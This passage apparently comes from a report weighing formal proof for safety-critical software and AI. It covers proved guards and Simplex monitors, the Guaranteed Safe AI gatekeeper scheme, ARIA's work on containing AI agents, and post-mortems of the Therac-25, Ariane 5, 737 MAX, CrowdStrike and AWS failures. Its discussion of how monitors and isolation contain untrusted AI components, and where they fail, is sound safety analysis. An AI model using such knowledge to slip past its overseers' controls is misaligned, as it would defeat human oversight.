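Another approach uses a second network to define the images that the proof covers. The competition includes a network that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, given that distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A tool then checks that a distance-measuring network gives roughly the right answer for every scene within a range of those five numbers. This covers a meaningful variety of images, but not real scenes that the drawing network would never produce. Testing is still needed to judge whether that network draws the world well enough.

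A rule requiring proof that a car recognises pedestrians would therefore be impossible to meet today, however good the tools were. Regulators can still ask for proof about how the car uses the network's outputs.

### A simple controller in reserve

Simplex is a design for using a complex controller that nobody has proved correct. Lui Sha, who developed it with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has nothing to do with the simplex method for linear constraints. A system built this way works as follows:

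1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the system would still be in a recoverable state after that action, meaning a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe.
3. If so, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the monitor switches to the simple controller, which has one modest job, such as stopping the vehicle or holding it steady.
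5. When the system is well inside the recoverable region again, the monitor may return control to the complex controller.

Engineers have to prove only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so the complex controller can be as large and unusual as they like. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a backup based on the 747's older control laws.

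Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. A monitor that acts ten times a second must brake before the gap shrinks to 40 metres, because the complex controller might accelerate until the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it could cover another 2 metres in that tenth of a second and would then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake once the gap falls below about 43.2 metres.

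The proof uses an invariant, as the proof of a loop does. The invariant is that the gap is at least as long as the car's stopping distance. The engineer shows that this holds at the start, and that braking and every action the monitor allows preserve it. This takes a few lines of algebra and a small program, and none of it involves the neural network.

It assumes that the brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared and that the distance reading is right. On ice the brakes might deliver only 1 metre per second squared, and the car would then need 200 metres to stop. If the monitor always assumed the road was icy, it would be safe in this respect, but the car would have to drive very slowly everywhere. Much of the engineering is choosing assumptions that are cautious enough without making the system useless.

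### Multiplying two small probabilities

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how much safety a guard can add in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…* (2012). They consider a complex main channel that fails on a fraction p_A of demands, and a second channel so simple that it may have no faults at all. Let p_B be the probability that it does have one. An accident requires the main channel to fail and the guard to be faulty, so

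probability of an accident per demand ≤ p_A × p_B

If the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the bound is 10^−4 × 10^−3 = 10^−7, or one in ten million.

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two programs in this way, because some inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by using the probability that the guard contains a fault, instead of its failure rate. Whether the guard has a fault does not change from one demand to the next, so if p_A is known, learning that the guard is faulty does not change the probability that the main channel will fail on the next demand. The bound is also cautious, because it treats a faulty guard as if it failed whenever the main channel did.

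This greatly reduces the testing needed. By the 3/r rule, about 30,000 demands without a failure support the claim about the main channel, whereas testing the whole system to one failure in ten million demands would take 30 million. If a company retrains its network, it has to repeat the 30,000 test demands but can keep the proof of the guard.

The figure for the guard is harder to justify. By the formula for past successes, a company would need to have built 998 similar guards without a fault to claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault in the next. A proof is a more practical source of confidence, though there is little data for converting that confidence into a probability.

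The multiplication is valid when the two probabilities are known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and one mistake can raise both. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the engineers overlooked a hazard. If they did, the guard is certainly faulty and the main channel fails once in 100 demands. If they did not, the guard is perfect and the main channel fails once in 10,000. On average, the main channel fails about once in 9,000 demands, and the guard has one chance in 1,000 of being faulty. Multiplying these averages gives about one in nine million. But the system can fail only if the hazard was overlooked, so the risk is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is about 90 times higher. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate allowance for mistakes that affect both channels.

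So the bound is most useful when one group decides what the main system should do and another, using different sources, decides what the guard should prevent. A guard can also step in when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby count this as a separate kind of failure, which matters whenever the fallback is itself risky, such as braking hard on a motorway.

### Proved parts under attack

The best practical test of combining a proved core with unproved parts came from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its engineers installed new software on a helicopter, and DARPA invited expert hackers to break in. According to Brookings, the flight-control system withstood repeated attempts, which is unusual because experienced hackers with direct, privileged access to software almost always find a way in.

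The helicopter was Boeing's Little Bird, which can fly with or without a pilot. As Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards explain in *The HACMS program* (2017), the engineers proved only part of its software. They divided the software into compartments and used seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, to keep them apart. The attackers started with full control of one unproved compartment, a Linux system that handled the camera. They could crash that compartment but could not reach the parts that flew the helicopter.

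A failed attack is only a test, and other attackers with more time might have done better. But the result, on a real aircraft, matched what the proof predicted. This is encouraging for containing AI components, because this kind of isolation works regardless of what the untrusted compartment is running. However, it doesn't block harmful instructions that the component is allowed to send.

A recent network security design shows the same limit. In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) built a gate that decides whether a logged-in user may make a particular web request. The gate packs the request, the user's role and up to eight rules into 75 bytes. An automatic solver proved that, for all possible values of those bytes, the code accepts a request exactly when the rules allow it. Administrators can therefore edit the rules for existing web addresses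 without a new proof.

The login component has not been proved correct. seL4 prevents it from tampering with the gate, but a fault in it could still give an ordinary operator the administrator role. The gate would then correctly let the operator change the security policy. Iammongkol and colleagues list 12 assumptions behind their result and claim only that the gate enforces its policy faithfully, whether or not the policy is good.

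### Guaranteed Safe AI

A braking monitor needs to know about one distance and one speed. A guard for an AI system that runs a power grid or plans a drug trial would have to predict far more. David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, set out a general scheme for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what people are unsure about;
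- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that anyone can check that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

For a power grid, the world model would contain the equations for power flow and a range of possible demand, and the specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next day to stay below one in a million. An AI system would propose a schedule for the power stations, with a proof that the schedule meets the specification. A gatekeeper would reject any schedule whose proof failed verification.

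This partly avoids the pedestrian problem, because the specification can refer to people and collisions in the world model instead of pixels. But somebody still has to link the model to what the cameras record and show that the model is accurate.

Andrew Dickson attacked the idea on this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, and that a proof about a model of the world guarantees nothing about the world. For simple machines over short periods, the model may be close enough. But the threats that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps to design a dangerous virus, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions. He doubts that more capable AI will change this soon enough to help. He also points out that someone who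 distrusts the maker of a physical system can't rely on a proof alone and would have to keep inspecting the actual hardware.

Supporters of the approach reply that they never promised certainty about the world. Nora Ammann, who worked on the programme that Dalrymple set up to develop these ideas, answered several critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In her view, a model can leave out details as long as the assumptions made about them are cautious, and engineers in other safety-critical fields already rely on such models. Supporters also expect AI to help people write the models and specifications, and think the first uses will be in limited areas such as energy or logistics.

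This is a good answer for power grids and supply chains, where engineers have spent decades comparing their models with reality. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that may talk to anyone about anything. Unlike a bridge, an AI system that searches for the best plan according to a model will also tend to choose plans that the model rates too optimistically, because those plans look best. Dickson's argument therefore doesn't rule out the limited uses, but it is a strong reason to doubt that proof will soon make general-purpose AI safe.

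### ARIA's change of course

The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA, a British government research agency. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. The demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

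That plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for the work. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought most of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that part into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, adds that the direction also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

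The applications have changed too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. It now concentrates on cybersecurity and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. One aim is to contain AI agents. When Dalrymple gave the interview, his favourite candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

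The programme, which is due to end in 2027, has moved away from the harder task of modelling the physical world towards software, where proof already works best. This doesn't show that the original idea was wrong, since ARIA gave other reasons for the change. Ammann still lists a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, essentially the Simplex design, as a possible later application. So far, no one has publicly demonstrated the full scheme on a critical physical system.

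### When a guard does not work

A guard needs something safe to switch to. Stopping is usually enough for a car or a factory robot, but an aircraft's fallback has to be a controller that can fly and land it, perhaps in bad weather with a failed engine. That controller is much harder to prove correct than a brake. A medical device may have no safe state if both giving and withholding a drug can kill the patient.

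Guards also fail when they depend on the same information as the system they watch. If a braking monitor gets its distances from the network that failed to see the pedestrian, it will let the car drive on, even though it behaves as its proof says it should. Even a rare shared error can account for most of the risk. The earlier example had one accident in ten million demands. If a sensor also misleads both the main channel and the guard once in a million demands, the total rises to about 11 in ten million, and a better proof of the guard would hardly reduce it. A separate radar would help if fog or dirt does not affect it in the same way as the camera.

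Other harms are hard to write as limits. Engineers can limit a speed or temperature, or forbid a write to another program's memory, but they have no formula for medical advice that is wrong for this patient, or for persuading someone to do something foolish. A guard can enforce a rough substitute, such as a ban on naming drug doses, but it will block some useful answers and let some dangerous ones through. People also disagree about where such limits should be. Ammann treats this as an open problem and has set aside part of the programme to study how the people affected could deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications.

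A proved guard is therefore a reasonable requirement for an AI component that controls a machine, provided the machine has a safe fallback and the guard has its own sensors. If either is missing, the guard may still be worth having, but its proof shouldn't count for much in the decision to deploy. For an AI system that mainly gives advice, a proved guard can restrict which files and tools the system can reach, but the quality of the advice has to be judged by other means.

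## Whether proof would have prevented known software failures

The argument from present practice starts from the fact that checked software still fails in use. Those failures are a reason to require proof if proof would have prevented them, but a weak one if the software met its specification. Five well-known cases are documented well enough to judge: a radiation machine, a rocket, an airliner, a security product and a cloud service. They are not a random sample, so they can show what kinds of failure occur but not how common each kind is. In each case it matters what the fault was, whether engineers could plausibly have written a specification that ruled it out, and how much of the system a proof would have had to cover.

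### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, which could treat cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals had eleven of the machines, and six people received massive overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does, and a turntable has to put a target and a filter between that beam and the patient. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could kill the patient.

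Earlier machines had hardware interlocks, which were circuits and mechanical devices that blocked the beam if anything was out of place. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that AECL replaced many of them with software checks. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so her account relies on lawsuits, letters and documents from the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices.

Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died after radiation overdoses from the Therac-25 in March and April 1986. Both times the operator had selected X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up to change this to electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, but it checked for changes to the prescription only during the first part of that time. One part of the program therefore kept the X-ray settings while another moved the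 turntable to the electron position. After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. The hospital's physicist later reproduced it, but only after practising until he could type fast enough.

A third patient, in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different fault. The program used a one-byte variable to record whether it still had to check the turntable, and zero meant no check was needed. It added 1 to this variable on every pass through its set-up routine, which ran several hundred times per treatment. A byte cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of these passes. Leveson and Turner estimated that the patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

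Both faults violate the simple rule that the beam never comes on unless the turntable is in the right position for it. A model checker would have tried an edit at every possible moment and every value of the counter, and found both. The proof would have had to cover all the tasks that ran at the same time, which would have been hard with the tools of the early 1980s but is a modest problem now. It would also have covered other faults that broke the same rule. Nobody can tell whether it would have prevented the first three overdoses, because nobody knows which faults caused them.

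Hardware interlocks would also have prevented the harm in Tyler. The older Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25 there. When new students practised on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, it blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week, but it hurt no one because independent circuits kept the beam off. The FDA eventually insisted on a hardware interlock for the Therac-25's turntable. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no faulty path through the code for scanning the beam and selecting its energy, but that code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence, so AECL added interlocks there as well.

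An interlock of this kind is a guard, and it probably costs less than a proof of the whole program. But it has to be independent of the software, and Leveson found 30 years later, in *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The two identical units that measured its position and movement, one of them a backup, had shut down within a twentieth of a second of each other. Their software had tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than 32,767, the maximum that integer can hold.

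The software came from Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up only a fifth as fast. The calculation that failed helped align the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers kept it to keep the two rockets' software the same.

Abstract interpretation would have raised an alarm at this conversion, since a tool can check for overflow without rocket-specific information. But the engineers had already had an equivalent warning. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reports that they had analysed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent, reasoning that those values were physically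 limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal velocity, that was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

A proof would have needed the same reasoning as an assumption:

if the value is never above 32,767, then the conversion never overflows.

The engineers could have justified the assumption from Ariane 4's trajectory, and the proof would have been valid for Ariane 4. It would have protected Ariane 5 only if someone had checked the assumption again against the new trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

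A proof might still have helped by putting the unit's limits in writing. Lions argues that declaring them would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory, and that such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. A stricter rule requiring proof for every value the variable could hold would have forced the engineers to protect the conversion, whichever rocket the unit flew on.

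The requirements were also at fault. Under them, a unit had to shut down its processor after any error, because the designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. The backup had already failed for the same reason as the primary unit. The rocket's main computer then treated the primary unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. Software that met this requirement would still have shut down both units after any software error they shared, even though their hardware was working.

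Testing could have caught the problem as well. Engineers could have fed the real unit simulated signals for the planned flight, and simulations after the accident reproduced the failure. The project had intended to include the real units in its full-flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS was a function in the 737 MAX's flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS used only the left sensor on that flight and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157, according to ENA (2022), the Ethiopian news agency. The American accident investigators, the NTSB, think a bird probably knocked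 the vane off the sensor in the second crash.

Boeing's engineers had rated the effect of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", a category that allows up to one such failure in 100,000 hours and does not require a second sensor. The next category, "hazardous", allows one in 10 million hours and generally requires readings from two sensors. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, trace the lower rating to assumptions about the pilots. Boeing expected them to react within three seconds, pull the nose up, and then trim away the remaining force by adjusting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, though they landed safely.

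Formal verification would have shown that MCAS met its requirements. The specification would also have looked complete, because a function that reads one sensor needs no rule for when two sensors disagree.

A formal model of the whole aircraft could have exposed the danger of repeated MCAS activations. During development, Boeing raised the distance MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, out of a possible 4.2. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots trimmed. If the stabilizer started at neutral and the pilots reversed less than 0.8 degrees of the first movement, a second full activation would drive it to its limit. A model checker that considered every possible pilot response would have found this sequence quickly. The KNKT says Boeing did not adequately assess repeated activations.

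An engineer who built Boeing's assumptions about pilots into a formal model of MCAS would have obtained a proof that the design was safe. The KNKT's final report, as quoted in AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures Boeing FAA and Crew* (2019), found that these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. An engineer following the guidelines would have had little reason to doubt them. Boeing fixed MCAS by changing its requirements, so that it now compares readings from both sensors.

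### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a data file that put more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The file contained new rules for detecting attacks, which CrowdStrike's program reads inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. One bad memory access there can crash the whole machine.

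CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of rule, which listed 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. When a new rule referred to the 21st, the program read past the end of the list and the computer crashed. The mismatch had been there since February, but nobody noticed because the test rules and the earlier live rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never looked for one. A separate tool checked the new file before release but missed the error because its programmers had assumed that the program would supply 21 values.

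A very simple property would have excluded this fault: the program never reads outside an array. The property applies to every program, so nobody has to foresee a particular accident to state it. A proof attempt would have failed at this line because nothing in the code prevented the out-of-bounds read.

A proof could have prevented the CrowdStrike crash only if it covered every file the program could receive, including bad ones. If engineers had assumed that the tool for checking files was correct, they could have proved the program safe for all approved files, and the crash would still have happened because the tool approved a bad one. Microsoft's certification had a similar gap, since its required tests covered the program with the files that existed at the time, but CrowdStrike could send new files afterwards.

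CrowdStrike's repairs were small. On the day of the crash, its engineers wrote a check that compares the two field counts when the program is built, and it was in use eight days later. They also added a check on the length of the list before each read. The first check is a small proof, much like the type-checking that Hoare credited to research on proof. It works even if nobody knows which count is right. That matters here because CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the mismatch the other way round, with a program that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21.

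The company could also have limited the harm without finding the fault, by sending the file to a few computers first. It now releases these updates in stages.

### The AWS outage

Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find Amazon's DynamoDB database in the Northern Virginia region. Many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on DynamoDB. The outage cut off the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

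The fault was in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that turns names on the internet into numerical addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines to which traffic should go. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* describes a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order:

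1. One Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the plan in force and starts to apply it, but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produces many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applies one of these everywhere, then starts to delete plans that are much older.
4. The first Enactor, which checks only once, overwrites the new plan with its old one.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deletes that old plan, which is now in force, and DynamoDB has no address.

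The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored DynamoDB in just under three hours. Other services took until the next afternoon, partly because the system that manages new virtual machines had built up a backlog it could not clear, and the engineers had no established procedure for that.

Model checking was designed for problems like this. The model would need one Planner, two Enactors, a few plans and the property that no Enactor deletes the plan in force. The tool would easily find a sequence this short. But the engineer would have to allow a delay of any length between the check and the write, because the fault occurs only when the check is out of date.

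Amazon's engineers had used this method on DynamoDB's design, but AWS does not say whether anyone had applied it to the DNS automation. Even a company that is good at formal verification has to choose where to use it, and a supporting system that normally works is easy to leave out. Likewise, a legal requirement would have covered this automation only if someone had classified it as critical. A proof would probably have prevented the outage by removing its trigger, but another event could still have exposed the backlog problem.

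### How the five compare

The verdicts in the table apply to proof of the software's properties, given the assumptions that engineers might reasonably have made beforehand.

| Failure | Fault | Harm | Kind of error | Would proof have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Missed edits and a counter that returned to zero, with no hardware interlock | Six overdoses, at least three deaths | Code | Would have, for the three overdoses with known faults |
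| Ariane 5, 1996 | Number too large for 16 bits, then a required shutdown | Loss of the rocket | Requirement and code | Might have, if someone had rechecked the assumption about velocity |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Repeated nose-down commands based on one faulty sensor | 346 deaths | Requirement, and interaction with the crew | Would not have |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Read past the end of a 20-item list | More than 8 million computers crashed | Code, and operation (no staged release) | Would have, if it covered every possible file |
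| AWS, 2025 | Old plan replaced a newer one, then clean-up deleted it | Services disrupted for over 14 hours | Interaction between programs | Might have, if engineers had modelled this system with long delays |

The worst of the five by far is the one that proof would have missed, though this is a single case.

### Requirement errors and coding errors

If most serious failures begin in requirements, proving code correct can prevent only a minority of them. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors were involved, and write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as conditions that nobody thought to handle. Rushby says much the same about flight software. All three have studied accidents closely, but Leveson and Turner give no figures, and Rushby's claim covers only one industry, which tests its software exceptionally carefully.

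How many failures a proof of the code could prevent depends heavily on the industry. Suppose a project starts with 100 dangerous errors in its requirements and 100 in its code. If reviews and tests remove 50 of the requirement errors and 99 of the coding errors, about 98 percent of the remaining errors are in the requirements, and a proof of the code could remove only the one coding error left. If a company with weaker tests removes half of each group, the remaining errors are split evenly, and a proof could remove up to 50. A high share of requirement errors can therefore mean that the checks on code are working well. It would be a bad reason to relax those checks, and it is weak evidence about industries that don't have them.

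Any such count also depends on how investigators classify each case. Someone could blame the Ariane failure on an unprotected line of code, on a specification that omitted the trajectory, or on the rule that shut the processor down. Lions's board attributed the failure to "specification and design errors". With five cases, moving Ariane from code to requirements raises the share of requirement errors from one in five to two in five. A larger survey would be less sensitive to any single choice, but its total would still depend on its rule for mixed cases.

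Formal methods apply to requirements as well as code, so even a reliable percentage would not settle how useful they are. Writing a precise requirement can reveal a case that everyone forgot, but it is less likely to reveal that a shared assumption, such as one about how fast pilots react, is wrong.

### Naming the property beforehand

People can easily overrate proof by assuming that engineers would have chosen to prove the property that would have prevented an accident. That property is easy to identify afterward, but beforehand engineers face thousands of properties they could try to prove, most of which will never matter.

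In four of these cases, though, there is some evidence of what the engineers had in mind beforehand. AECL's 1983 safety analysis listed "Computer selects wrong mode" as a possible event, two years before the first overdose. It gave the event a probability of about 4 in a billion without justification, and it excluded software faults on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. A duty to prove that the computer could not select the wrong mode would have made AECL examine this danger, which it had identified but not investigated.

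The Ariane engineers had identified the dangerous variable but reasoned that it was safe. AWS engineers had built in a check that a plan was newer than the one it replaced, so they clearly knew that an old plan must not overwrite a new one. Boeing's engineers had considered unwanted activation and concluded that the pilots could handle it. Only the CrowdStrike report contains no sign that anyone had thought of the specific danger, and in that case the property to be proved was so general that nobody needed to anticipate the danger in order to specify it.

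A regulator could require proof of properties that apply to every program, or that address a hazard the company has already listed, without predicting the next accident. Hindsight is therefore less of a problem for these properties. It remains a serious problem for properties that depend on assumptions about the world outside the software, because engineers normally rely on the same assumptions in the proof as in the design.

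The same caution applies to the alternatives to proof, which also look obvious in hindsight. An interlock, a realistic simulation, a second sensor and a staged release would have prevented or limited much of the harm. In most of these cases, engineers had several possible remedies, and proof was often not the cheapest.

The failures refute neither side. The MAX crashes are poor evidence for requiring proof of code, because the code would have passed verification. The CrowdStrike crash is also poor evidence that society has knowingly accepted the risks of unproved software, because CrowdStrike's customers never weighed the risk that its software would try to read a 21st item from a 20-item list. The company removed that risk within days of learning of it.

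## What a proof leaves out

Software that has been proved correct can still fail, and researchers now know a fair amount about where it fails. People argued about the value of program proofs long before they had that evidence, and two of the early objections still matter.

### Who reads the proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. After a proof is published, colleagues read it, explain it to one another, look for shorter versions and use the theorem in their own work, where a mistake would eventually cause trouble. Mathematicians discover through this process that many published proofs are wrong.

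A proof of a program gets none of this attention because it is long and dull, and it concerns one program that will soon change. The three imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so in their view there is little reason to believe it.

Machine checking answers part of this, because a checker goes through every line, however long the proof is. People then have to trust the checker, which many others also use on unrelated proofs, and the specification, which may be short enough to read. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The formal specifications are much smaller than both the code and the written standards. The proofs are much larger, and AI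 agents did most of the proof work. Social scrutiny can still work if people read the specifications, but they don't always.

### A proof about a description

The philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof shows that a conclusion follows from axioms, so if the axioms describe an abstract machine, the conclusion does too. Only observation can show whether a physical computer behaves as the axioms describe, and observation can always turn out to be wrong. Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee how a program would perform on a real machine.

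Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, protested to the journal that Fetzer had misunderstood what people in the field were trying to do. Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave, but the same limit applies to an engineer's calculation that a bridge will carry its load. That calculation is about idealised steel, and it is still worth doing. A program proof moves the doubt from the program's logic to the trusted base, which people can test separately and reuse for other programs. Fetzer's objection matters most when someone advertises a program as proven correct without stating the proof's assumptions.

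The formal proof of VIPER did not cover the whole design. VIPER was a simple microprocessor that the British Ministry of Defence's research establishment at Malvern designed in the 1980s for safety-critical work. The designers described the chip at four levels of detail: what each instruction does, a state machine that carries them out, a diagram of the chip's main blocks, and the individual gates. A full proof would have linked each level to the next. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, completed a machine-checked proof linking the instructions to the state machine, but only part of the proof linking the state machine to the blocks. To check the gates against the blocks, the designers relied largely on systematic simulation.

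Promotional material presented VIPER as a chip proved to conform to its specification. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn objected that a proof can relate one description to another, but neither a physical chip nor a designer's intention is a description. A review for NASA also found that the published work did not amount to a proof of the design.

Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER and sold few of the chips, sued the ministry in January 1991 over its claims about the proof. The dispute was about the word "proved" and did not involve an accident. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no court ruled on what the word means. Three months after Charter sued, the ministry published its interim standard requiring formal proof. Donald MacKenzie described the dispute that year in *The Fangs of the VIPER*.

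### Csmith and CompCert

The fairest comparison of proved and unproved software comes from compilers, because researchers tested both kinds with the same tool. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, describes the tool, Csmith, which generates random C programs designed to have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran every compiled version. If one version printed a different answer from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault.

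"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown faults. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source does. The compiler-testing tool Csmith found faults in it, as in the other compilers it tested, but none in its proved optimisation stages, where the others had many. Some of CompCert's faults were in its unproved front end, which turned the text of a C program into the compiler's first internal form. Others appeared when a function needed a very large block of memory. CompCert then produced PowerPC instructions with an offset too large for the 16 bits available. Its formal description of the processor omitted this limit because its developers expected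 the assembler, a later tool, to reject oversized values.

CompCert's developers fixed these faults. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong code from the newer version and found none, though they had found some from every other compiler they tested.

### Three proved distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that let several servers keep consistent copies of data. The researchers found the faults by reading code and testing.

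| Where the fault was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A duplicated network packet made the copies inconsistent |
| Specification | 3 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request only once |
| Proof tools | 2 | A tool accepted an incorrect program because the prover had crashed |

The researchers found no fault in the proved protocols, which are usually the hardest part of such a system to get right. The 16 faults they did find were still serious, since some crashed servers or lost data. Most were at the border between proved and unproved code, where an assumption in the proof didn't hold. They built a testing tool that concentrates on this border, and it could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

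These were prototypes, so the count may overstate what a finished product would contain.

### A Wi-Fi protocol with a security proof

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford published a proof that this exchange keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption anyway, with an attack called KRACK (*Key Reinstallation Attacks*, 2017).

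When the phone receives the third message, it replies with the fourth and then installs the key. If the fourth is lost, the router sends the third again, and the phone installs the same key a second time. This resets a counter that is supposed to give every packet a different stream of random-looking bits. An attacker only has to block the fourth message to make the phone use the same stream k for two messages, m₁ and m₂. Encryption combines each message with the stream by an operation written ⊕, which cancels when applied twice:

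(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The attacker can compute the left side from the two encrypted packets, without the key. Anyone who knows or can guess one message can then work out the other.

Vanhoef and Piessens noted that their attack does not contradict the 2005 proof, because the key stays secret and both identities are genuine. But the model behind the proof didn't include a device installing the key, so nobody could state in it that a device must not install the same key twice. Checking the proof by machine would not have revealed this omission.

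Manufacturers fixed their devices with software updates. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a machine-checked proof that the patched protocol is secure against this kind of attack. Their model includes the counters and repeated installation, which only the attack had shown to be necessary.

### lean-zip

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs and have a computer check them. In early 2026 AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved properties of the result, called lean-zip. The main theorem is

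decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

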